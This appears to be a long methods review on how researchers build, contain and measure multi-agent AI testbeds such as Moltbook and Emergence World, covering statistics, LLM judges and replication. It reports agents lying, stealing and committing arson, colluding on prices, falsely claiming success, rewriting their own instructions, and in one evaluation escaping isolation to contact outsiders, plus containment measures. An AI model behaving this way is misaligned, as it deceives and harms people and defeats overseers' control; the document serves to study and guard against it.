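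Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that only about 1 per cent of links between agents were mutual, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. The true rate is probably higher, because Li had the text of only 11.6 per cent of comments, and a link appears mutual only if the data include comments in both directions. If the comments were a random sample and each agent in a pair had commented on the other only once, the true rate would be about 9 per cent. This is only a rough correction, because the sample wasn't random.

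*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tested whether Moltbook agents influence each other. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, agents did not write more like another agent after commenting on its post, and upvotes had no measurable effect on what agents wrote. This seems to contradict the Chirper results, but the Moltbook data came from the network's first weeks, while the Chirper agents had up to a year to become more alike.

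A longer study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), analysed almost five months of posts and comments and found only weak signs that Moltbook agents converge. It measured how much an agent's output varied within a week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts about 0.89. In the groups compared, Moltbook agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' did not. So the agents became more repetitive, but only 45 per cent of those observed for at least four weeks began to write more like other agents.

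### Who is behind a post?

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to found a religion, claim consciousness and turn against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* assumes that no humans take part in the network. However, Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated 1.5 million registered agents. Li also cites an investigation that found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

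To separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones, Li looked at when they posted. Moltbook's standard instructions have agents check the site at intervals of at least four hours, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of gaps / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced.

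But agents can post irregularly without any human help. Suppose an agent checks Moltbook every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the CoV is 0.71, which is above the 0.5 cutoff, so Li's method would not class the agent as autonomous. The CoV would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted on more than three-quarters of its visits.

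A security breach early in the study also took Moltbook offline, for 44 hours according to Li. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for all fourteen days except for one 48-hour gap, the intervals between its posts would have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 1.1, and the agent would count as human-influenced unless the researcher excluded the gap.

Li uses the shutdown to check the method, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, which Li interprets as human-operated agents returning first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent over the next few days, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did. These explanations conflict, so the shutdown doesn't firmly validate the method. Li also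 had no posts of known origin, and signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language, did not match the timing.

Li also traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each, and found that none of these agents was clearly autonomous. Only four of the six could be classified by timing. If 15.3 per cent of agents are autonomous, a random four would include none about half the time. The finding is therefore weak evidence that people started the trends, though they may well have done so.

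Very fast posting is better evidence of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, including some of more than 500 characters that appeared milliseconds apart. No person can type that fast, but a person may still have told the software what to write. Li found that four accounts wrote about a third of the sampled comments, and attributes all four accounts to a single human operator.

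An agent can post on a regular schedule while its owner keeps changing what it writes about, so surveying owners can reveal influence that posting times don't show. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners and found that 50 had changed their agent's setup during the survey's reference period, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. One owner they interviewed broadened his agent's topics because it was "always responding to the same stuff". The survey covered only owners of relatively distinctive agents, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable response, so other owners may intervene less.

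*When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that even an agent left alone follows files that set its beliefs, tone and posting rules, as chosen by its owner. Agents on Moltbook therefore have different degrees of autonomy, and a method that classifies each one as either autonomous or not will miss much of the owners' influence.

Researchers can regain some control by adding their own agents to an open network. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added agents to Moltbook, giving some full freedom to act and telling others not to keep memories. The researchers knew their own agents' instructions, but not those of the agents around them.

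### Containment

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call lists containment among its requirements for testbeds. Anderson discusses a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which supposedly isolated agents reached each other and an outside company. Designers should therefore plan for any single barrier to fail, and decide what agents are allowed to reach before choosing their tasks.

Mock services imitate an email provider, bank or shop without affecting anyone outside the testbed. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI Village agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. With a mock email service, the organisers could have observed the same attempts without bothering anyone, but they wouldn't have learned how real recipients respond. Agents might also behave differently if they notice that a service is fake.

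If agents need some real services, the network can block everything except a short list of approved addresses. Worlds should also not share anything agents can write to, so that each run stays independent.

Each agent should also have its own accounts, created for the test, with strict spending limits. Researchers can then withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others, and tell from the logs which agent did what. The agent must not be able to change the limits. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents could rewrite their own instructions, so a rule in those instructions would have been a weak safeguard. The agents ran on separate virtual machines, which kept them away from the researchers' personal computers.

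A stopping rule specifies in advance which events end a run, such as contact with an unapproved address or spending above a limit. Software should enforce it, because people may react too slowly. Kapoor and colleagues checked their agent daily, but it submitted its app within about 45 minutes, so Apple could easily have received the invented phone number before the next check. As a final safeguard, a person had to approve the app's public release. Runs that trigger a stopping rule should stay in the results, because discarding them would remove some of the worst failures from the data.

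An environment can have technical barriers and still involve outsiders who haven't agreed to take part. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) reproduces a message from a sender that identified itself as an autonomous Claude agent. The sender had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The three rules it listed forbade borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents or evading identity checks, and claiming to be human, but not emailing strangers.

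Kapoor and colleagues stopped their rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them. This gave Apple time to prepare for many more apps made by agents, but telling a company afterwards isn't the same as asking for its consent. Researchers who put their own agents on Moltbook face a similar problem, because those agents may influence other people's agents without those people knowing.

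Researchers can ask for consent without ruining an experiment. For example, volunteers could agree to receive messages from AI agents at some point over the next month without being told which messages those are. These volunteers would probably be more suspicious than people who had never heard of the study, so researchers might underestimate how easily agents can deceive strangers.

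## Recording and measuring group behaviour

Researchers have to work from a log of what each agent did, whether the agents run in a sealed town or on the open internet. The first Emergence World study logged 70,489 actions. In one entry from the Grok town, an agent called Flora used the credit-stealing tool on another agent, Anchor. To make claims about a group from such entries, researchers first code them as events, for instance by counting each successful use of that tool as a theft. They then combine the events into an indicator, such as the number of crimes in a town, and compare it with a reference, such as the number in a town that ran on another model.

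The share of successful attacks that used a particular route can mean little unless it is compared with how common that route was overall. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, analysed a collection of attacks on agents. The harmful content came through an outside service's response in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks and in 84.6 per cent of the tasks they could classify, so the first figure is not evidence that this route is more dangerous than others.

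Claims about what happened in a group are easier to verify than claims about what caused it or what the agents intended. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed in the vending game, the program could record both prices directly. The timing makes it likely that Opus 5 cut its own price because Sol did, but confirming this would take a rerun without Sol's cut. The only evidence that Sol already planned to cheat when it proposed the agreement would be text. Even if Sol's reasoning mentioned such a plan, a model's written reasoning may not match what drove its choice.

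### Four indicators from Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues score each town on eleven indicators. Four cover survival, crime, voting and the economy. The other seven cover the places agents visit, the tools they use, the new tools they create, their public writing, their relationships, additions to the constitution, and lies and similar misconduct.

Survival is the number of agents alive after 15 days. The software records this, so the count is reliable, but it doesn't distinguish agents that ran out of energy from agents that the others voted to delete. The overall labels that Akkil and colleagues gave the towns are less reliable. They called the GPT-5-mini town dysfunctional, but their definition of dysfunction requires an intact population, and all ten agents had died, which meets their definition of collapse.

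The crime indicator counts successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. Because it is a running total, a town that dies out early can have a low count despite a high crime rate. The Grok town had fewer crimes than the mixed town (183 compared with 237), but its agents committed about 46 a day, while the mixed town's agents committed about 16.

The total also leaves out the circumstances of each crime. The only Claude agent with recorded crimes in the mixed town acted after another agent had twice burned down its home. Its three recorded crimes were two thefts and a threat, but only the thefts are on the indicator's list. The agents' prompt described violence as criminal but listed punching as one way to gain the influence every agent needed, so the indicator partly measures how each model resolved that contradiction.

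The share of votes in favour is meant to show whether a population deliberates. Akkil and colleagues regard 55 to 85 per cent as healthy, and treat a lower share as a sign of gridlock and a higher one as a sign of rubber-stamping. The Claude town's share, 98 per cent of 332 votes on 58 proposals, is in the rubber-stamping range. But the agents may have discussed their proposals beforehand and submitted only those that others liked, in which case the near-unanimity would reflect good preparation.

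The voting rules may also have hidden dissent. With ten agents, a proposal needs seven supporters, including the proposer, so it passes automatically once six others have voted for it. If seven agents support a proposal and three oppose it, and voting stops after the supporters vote first, the log records six votes to none, or 100 per cent approval, although real support was 70 per cent. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that many votes ended this way.

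To tell agreement from rubber-stamping, researchers could check whether agents opened each proposal before voting on it, since the log records this. They could also plant a proposal that would clearly harm most voters. Agents that exercise judgement should reject it.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the agents' credits are distributed. It is 0 if all agents have the same amount and approaches 1 if one agent in a large population has everything. For n agents,

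G = (sum of the differences between all pairs) / (n² × average)

Suppose four agents have 0, 2, 4 and 6 credits. The six pairs differ by 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2, for a total of 20. The average is 3, so G is 20 / (16 × 3), or about 0.42.

Akkil and colleagues include only survivors in this calculation. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, so the poorest are probably among the first to die. If the agent with no credits dies, G for the other three is 8 / (9 × 4), or 0.22. The town now looks much more equal, although no survivor has gained or lost credits.

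A small population also limits how high G can go. With three agents, it can't exceed 0.67, even if one of them has everything. The mixed town's three survivors had a G of 0.59, just under the 0.60 that Akkil and colleagues treat as substantial concentration. If Akkil and colleagues used the formula above, the richest survivor held about nine-tenths of the credits.

### Language models as judges

Agents use the same messaging tools to lie as to tell the truth, so a program can't simply count lies. Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every logged action and flag possible deception. They then checked each of its 81 flags against records the agents could not alter, such as the credit ledger, votes and action log.

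| Result of the check | Flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed deception | 39 | An agent with about 15 credits begged for one because it was "dying" |
| Declared experiment | 11 | Agents planned to spread a false claim to see how others would react |
| False alarm | 14 | An agent truthfully reported a theft and an act of arson |
| Impossible to check | 17 | An agent claimed to have rewritten the ledger |

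Between 48 and 83 per cent of the 81 flags were correct, depending on how one counts the experiments and the claims that nobody could check. There were also fewer separate lies than flags. The 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes, because an agent that sent one false claim to five others received five flags.

The records also helped to separate what agents said from what they did. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times. But across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals, and in one of these the recipient returned the money.

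This kind of check works only for claims about things the software tracks. A ledger can disprove "I have no credits", but it can't show that an agent withheld something the others needed to know, gave a true but misleading account or never meant to keep a promise. If sellers keep prices high without exchanging messages, the prices are the only evidence. The judge may also miss subtle deception because it received at most 300 characters of each action's details.

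Akkil and colleagues don't estimate how many lies the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that researchers should measure a judge's misses and correct their results for them, because a judge can agree well with people overall and still overlook many failures. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 messages and people confirm that 60 are lies. They then read 500 of the other 9,900 messages, chosen at random, and find five lies, or 1 per cent. The judge has probably missed around 99 lies, so the total is about 159 instead of 60. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five lies.

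How well judges perform depends heavily on the task. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a judge and a human expert disagreed on only one of 16 rounds in a long interaction, and the judge correctly treated a small arithmetic error as an honest mistake. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a model labelled deceptive acts in 48 game logs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between the model and people.

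Judges did much worse when they had to tell agents' false claims of success from true ones. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), no judge scored above 0.65 on one benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges a full description of the task did not solve the problem. A confident report of success reads much the same whether or not it is true, so checking the final state of the world is far safer.

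The choice of judge can also change the results. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), several judges graded the same logs. All found more deception when agents were instructed to deceive, but they sometimes differed substantially on how much. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which covered 37 social science tasks, errors by the models that labelled the text led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31 to 50 per cent of cases, even when the models were highly capable. Judges are therefore probably more trustworthy for large differences between groups than for small differences or exact rates.

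### Tests with a floor and a ceiling

Whether 62 per cent accuracy is good depends on what a very simple strategy and a perfect one would achieve. Anthropic used both as reference points in a test of whether agents notice that a source is lying. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener. Because the scouts' reports overlap, a lie eventually contradicts what honest scouts have said.

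The floor is a policy that trusts everyone and averages all the reports. The ceiling is an oracle that ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept an accuracy of about 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. The two reference points turn such figures into a share of the possible improvement:

share of gap closed = (agent − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

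Anthropic found that newer models closed more of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. If the floor were 0.60 and the ceiling 0.90, Mythos 5 would have closed 83 per cent of the gap and the Sonnet models 7 per cent.

The scouts follow a script, so all the models face the same kind of liar and a poor score must be due to the listener. But a scripted scout doesn't respond when it is caught, whereas a lying agent might.

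In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, at least three of the four chose the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because they did not share their facts or did not act on them. Random voting would have produced a majority for the better option 31 per cent of the time, so the weakest groups did worse than chance.

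Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, independently found the same problem. In one of their tasks, four agents decide where to evacuate people. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river has almost reached the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents must combine these facts to work out that North Hill, which is still accessible by car, is the best choice.

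Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, agents in groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

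GPT-4.1 agents did better than people when they had all the facts but gained less from discussion. Some of GPT-4.1's gap in the full benchmark comes from how Li and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept 57 of the 65 tasks because GPT-4.1 had done well on them with all the facts and badly with only some of the facts.

Researchers should test agents both when facts are split among honest agents and when one source lies. An agent that believed every lone dissenter would do well on the first test but badly on the second.

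### Measuring influence and spread

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate agents' influence on each other from similar choices they make independently. Agents read the lyrics of new songs and recommended some of them. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one world in which agents acted independently and 16 in which agents saw how often others had recommended each song. Eight of these 16 worlds also listed the most popular songs first.

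One of Hashemi and colleagues' measures is unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between pairs of worlds. If a song gets 10, 3 and 2 per cent in three worlds, the differences are 7, 8 and 1 percentage points, and the average is 5.3. They repeatedly split the independent world's agents into two random halves and compared the halves to find out how much difference chance alone would produce.

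Outcomes were less predictable for all 13 models when agents saw the recommendations. When popular songs appeared first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its popularity in the independent world did. More capable models generally followed the crowd less.

If a testbed has no independent world to compare the log against, researchers can build a baseline from the log. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures how well the states of individual agents predict what the group does next, then repeats the calculation after shuffling blocks of the data. If the real data predict the group's behaviour no better than the shuffled data, the test gives no evidence of coordination.

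To predict how far something will spread, researchers can start with a single agent. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told a small model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too, repeating the question 200 times for each combination of numbers. They then ran networks of 1,000 such agents and measured what fraction eventually shared the post, and how many had to share it at the start for it to reach at least half the network.

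Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many accounts it followed, not only on the fraction of them that had shared it. Agents shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A testbed in which agents have ten contacts could therefore badly underestimate spread among agents with a hundred. Measurements that took the number of contacts into account predicted the results in the full networks well. But these agents had no memory, and agents that remember who has misled them would probably be harder to predict.

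Researchers can also measure how behaviour spreads on live networks. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identifies 10,323 cascades on Moltbook, most of them phrases or other text that agents copied. Agents were more likely to join a cascade the more times they had seen the text, but each additional exposure had a smaller effect. Repetition may not be the cause, because the agents that saw a text most often may also have been the most active.

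A good test of how a belief spreads among agents should also measure how hard the belief is to remove. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), Banerjee and Moghaddas report that a consensus among agents is far harder to remove than to establish. A testbed that counts only the endorsements needed to spread a harmless false claim would therefore underestimate the number of corrections needed to remove it.

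### Tracing a failure to its cause

Researchers often explain a failure by having a person or a language model read the log and name the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that this can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They recommend rerunning from a saved point with only the suspected cause changed, as an investigator could do for the cancelled poster order. They had two language models review 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that had continued the same agent from a restored state, and the other found only three.

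Suppose three sellers have formed a cartel, and researchers suspect that one message caused it. They restart the market from just before the message, 20 times with it and 20 times without it. The sellers form a cartel in 16 of the runs with the message and 6 of the runs without it. The message therefore raised the chance of a cartel from about 30 to 80 per cent, though a cartel sometimes formed without it.

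*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a less demanding test, in which a step counts as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. The test can identify the wrong step, because agents sometimes succeed by luck. If they would succeed in one rerun out of five with no replacement, trying five replacements would produce at least one success 67 per cent of the time, even for a step that did not contribute to the failure.

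Deleting a message to measure its effect can also mislead, since other agents may react to the silence. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method that keeps everything before an agent's decision the same, samples other messages the agent might have sent, and compares the results.

Researchers can test how a communication channel affects the group by closing it for the whole run, as Anthropic did with private messages in its pricing game. The effect of removing an agent is harder to interpret, because a market with two sellers differs from one with three, whichever seller is removed. Researchers can keep the number of agents the same by replacing the agent with a simple program or a different base model. Huang and colleagues changed one feature of the group at a time, such as who could talk to whom, and kept the agents' roles, prompts and goals fixed.

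Removing one possible cause at a time can miss causes when any one of them would be enough. If two sellers each propose the cartel and either proposal would be enough to form it, deleting one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that handles such cases with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each cause over every possible order. Whichever proposal is added first raises the chance of a cartel from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.5.

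The rerun has to start before the suspected cause has had any effect. If researchers delete a proposal from one seller's memory after the others have raised their prices, that seller will face higher prices with nothing in its memory to explain them. Researchers also need some reruns with no changes, because a restored copy may not behave like the original. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests, copies restored from the same saved state all agreed with each other but differed from the original run in as many as 20 of 24 cases.

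## Repeated runs and what one run can show

In the second Emergence World study, none of the ten agents in the GPT town read another agent's leaked diary. If the others were following the agent that publicly promised not to look, the town made a single decision, and reporting that ten out of ten agents behaved well would overstate the evidence. If that agent had instead announced that it had found something interesting, all ten might have looked.

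### Why the world is the unit of observation

Agents that influence each other share a history, so each one's behaviour is partly a consequence of the others'. Separate worlds are independent of each other as long as nothing passes between them. Education researchers have the same problem with pupils who share a classroom. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, call it a particularly common error to treat such learners as independent observations. The usual correction is the design effect:

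design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of agents in each world. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variation that is between worlds rather than between agents in the same world. It is 0 if all worlds have the same average, and 1 if agents within a world are identical but worlds differ. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information.

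If researchers run ten worlds of 50 agents and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, so the 500 agents provide about as much information as 46 independent ones. The value of 0.2 is illustrative. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, so 0.2 is at the high end for studies of people.

Adding agents to each world provides little extra information. Ten worlds of 1,000 agents would provide about as much information as 50 independent agents, whereas twenty worlds of 50 would provide as much as about 93. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 independent people per group, at the usual levels of significance and power. With ρ at 0.2, each condition would need 14 worlds of 50 agents or 13 worlds of 500. If the outcome belongs to the whole world,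 such as whether the lake collapsed, each world provides one observation however many agents live in it.

Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, and a few runs are not enough to estimate it well. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) estimated ρ in groups of eight copies of a Qwen model. Some groups discussed a budget for 30 rounds, while others had the same instructions but never talked. The estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. A negative value means that agents in the same world differ more than they would by chance. The highest estimate came from agents that had never interacted, whose true correlation should be close to zero. With only five to eight runs per condition, a low estimate is therefore poor evidence that agents are independent.

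Zheng and colleagues argue that interaction breaks independence because it changed the agents' answers to a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. In one of two scenarios, the answers shifted by an average of 1.68 points, summed over five traits, compared with 0.76 points in groups that never talked. But agents that wrote private reflections instead, with the same number of model calls and no partner, shifted by 1.45 points. The difference between 1.68 and 1.45 could be due to chance, so generating a long history, even alone, may explain much of the shift. Counting worlds rather than agents is still safer because it gives valid margins of error whether or not the agents influenced each other, though it loses some precision if they did not.

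### How many runs are enough

Suppose a population runs ten times without a collapse. If the true collapse rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10. It falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten runs without a collapse rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only collapse rates above about 26 per cent. A population that collapses one time in five would still survive all ten runs 11 per cent of the time. A single run without a collapse rules out only rates above 95 per cent. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each Emergence World town, which is therefore weak evidence of how often such a town survives.

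Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes 299. At the earlier estimate of $108,000 for 15 days in a thousand-agent town, 59 runs would cost about $6.4 million. Looking for rare failures is much cheaper in small worlds, but it only works for failures that can occur there.

Comparing two conditions also takes more runs than researchers often do. A permutation test measures how often randomly dividing the runs into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs per condition, there are 20 possible divisions. Even if all three runs in one condition score higher than all three in the other, 2 of the 20 divisions are that extreme, so the p-value can't go below 0.10. With four runs per condition, there are 70 divisions and the lowest possible p-value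 is about 0.03. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with three runs per condition, which is enough for a first look at how much runs vary but too few for this test to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Fifty agents in ten worlds

Alisch and colleagues, most of whom work at Prior Computers, ran their closed social network ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 700 hours in total. The 50 agents had fixed personas, wrote their own memories and had no assigned goal. They could communicate through a public feed, private messages and shared group workspaces.

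At eleven scheduled points over 65 hours, the software saved each agent's complete state, including its persona, memory and conversation history. The researchers then loaded copies of the agents outside the running world and gave them a set of tests. This let them measure the agents repeatedly without affecting what happened next, since agents tested inside the world might have remembered the questions and discussed them with others.

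Researchers can also restart a world from a saved state, as they would to trace a failure. But ten continuations of one state all begin with the same relationships among agents, friendly or hostile, so they show what tends to follow from that state and can't replace ten worlds run from the beginning.

Alisch and colleagues checked 37 measures of the worlds, such as network density and the chance that a pair stays in contact, and counted 32 as stable. They called a measure stable if its standard deviation across the ten worlds was less than 0.71 times its average. This standard is lenient, since a measure with an average of 10 could have a standard deviation of 7 and still pass. But most measures varied far less, and among the 31 they plot, the median measure had a standard deviation of 17 per cent of its average.

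The five measures that failed describe whether agents prefer contacts who resemble them, for example by coming from the same region. Their averages were close to zero, so dividing the variation by the average makes even small differences between worlds look large. The failures therefore don't show that this preference differed greatly between worlds.

### Whether the same pairs form again

Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs. In an average world, about 81 of these became lasting pairs, in which the two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. To find out whether particular agents are drawn to each other, Alisch and colleagues counted the lasting pairs that formed in several worlds and compared the counts with those expected by chance under two null models.

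The simpler null model gives every pair the same 6.6 per cent chance of lasting in each world. It does not account for differences in sociability, and two very sociable agents will often end up together without any special attraction. The stricter null model keeps each agent's number of lasting partners and shuffles who they are. For example, if Ana is paired with Ben and Carl with Dina, a shuffle could pair Ana with Dina and Carl with Ben. Alisch and colleagues shuffled each world 400 times.

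| Pair lasted in at least | Observed pairs | Simpler null model | Stricter null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world | 544 | 605 | 549 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more worlds, almost seven times as many as the simpler null model predicts but only 1.9 times as many as the stricter one does. Sociability therefore explains much of the apparent attraction. The remaining excess is unlikely to be chance, since fewer than one shuffle in 400 produced as many such pairs. The excess was significant when the cutoff for a lasting pair was anywhere from five to ten hours of contact, but it disappeared with a cutoff of four.

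Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 lasted in only one. An average world had 81 lasting pairs, of which only about ten belonged to the group of 23. A single run of this population would therefore have given a good estimate of how many lasting pairs form, but it would have been a poor guide to which agents pair up in the next run.

The reference configuration, which combined Qwen3.5-122B with one set of personas, was the only one with more recurring pairs than the stricter null model predicted. Alisch and colleagues also ran ten worlds with the same personas on Llama 4 Scout. No pair lasted in four or more of these worlds, although the stricter null model predicted 1.9 such pairs. If Llama had shown the same excess as Qwen, the expected number would have been about 3.7, and the chance of seeing none would have been only about 2 per cent.

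Three other sets of personas, with five worlds each, also showed no excess. Those results are harder to interpret because five worlds are too few to detect the effect reliably. When Alisch and colleagues repeatedly picked five of the ten reference worlds at random, they typically couldn't detect the effect there either.

A single run can also mislead, as the Llama worlds show. Emotions at first contact helped predict which pairs would last with Qwen but not with Llama, and only repeated runs revealed this difference. In the first Llama world, pairs whose first messages expressed strong and similar emotions were 1.39 times as likely as average to last. Across all ten Llama worlds, the ratio was 1.04, so the other nine averaged about 1.00.

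### Swapping personas and memories

Alisch and colleagues used the saved states to test whether an agent's behaviour comes from its persona or its experiences. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate world, then swapped either its persona or its memories with those of twenty ordinary agents. All the resulting agents took the same tests, which gave 105 measures.

The researchers placed each agent on a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents' results and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. Unaltered ordinary agents scored 0.19 on average and the authoritarian agent 0.90. Ordinary agents with the authoritarian agent's memories scored 0.60, and the authoritarian persona with ordinary agents' memories scored 0.57.

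Each of the twenty recipients took the tests at ten saved points. Alisch and colleagues averaged the scores into one result per recipient, since an agent's successive scores aren't independent. However, the same authoritarian agent was the donor in all twenty exchanges, so the study has only one observation of a donor. Another donor's persona might outweigh its memories.

The researchers also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, in a running world and let it continue for 24 hours. Without the swap, Leonard's lasting partner Mary sent him 574 messages in that time. After the swap, she sent him none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn, who now had Leonard's memories. This shows that a relationship can follow an agent's memories to a different persona, but one run per condition can't show how often that would happen.

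### Why runs differ

The ten reference worlds started from identical conditions but diverged, because models pick words partly at random and small differences then changed the timing of agents' actions. Other testbeds have further sources of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts these sources by where they enter the system, because each needs a different remedy.

| Source of variation | What can fix it | Limitation |
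|---|---|---|
| Sampling of words | A fixed random seed | The model, its input and the numerical calculation must also be identical |
| Timing of replies | A set turn order, or replay of the recorded order | Agents can no longer race each other |
| Model updates | Pinned versions of the model and the software that runs it | Users of a hosted model can rarely do this |
| Live data | Saved web pages and tool results | Saved data doesn't respond to new actions |
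| Prompt wording | An exact, stored copy of every prompt | The result may hold only for that wording |

A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices. Reusing a seed can at best reproduce the same run, so ten runs with one seed could amount to a single observation. To get independent runs, researchers should use a different seed for each and record it. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with seeds 42 to 71. Alisch and colleagues fixed no seeds. Their runs can still be used to estimate how much worlds vary, but nobody can regenerate a particular world exactly.

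With a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, even a fixed seed often isn't enough to reproduce a run. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

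Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the software divides up such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same answer every time. It gives the primary reason for varying replies as changes in the server's load, which change the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). A researcher's results can therefore depend on how many requests other customers are sending. The numerical differences are tiny, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they can significantly affect the text when the model samples its words at random. In a population of agents, one changed word can alter another agent's reply and soon the rest of the run.

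Researchers who run models on their own machines can prevent this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software whose calculations don't depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction is a tractable engineering problem, though it slows the model down. The testbed would also have to deliver messages in the same order each time, because changing the order changes an agent's input.

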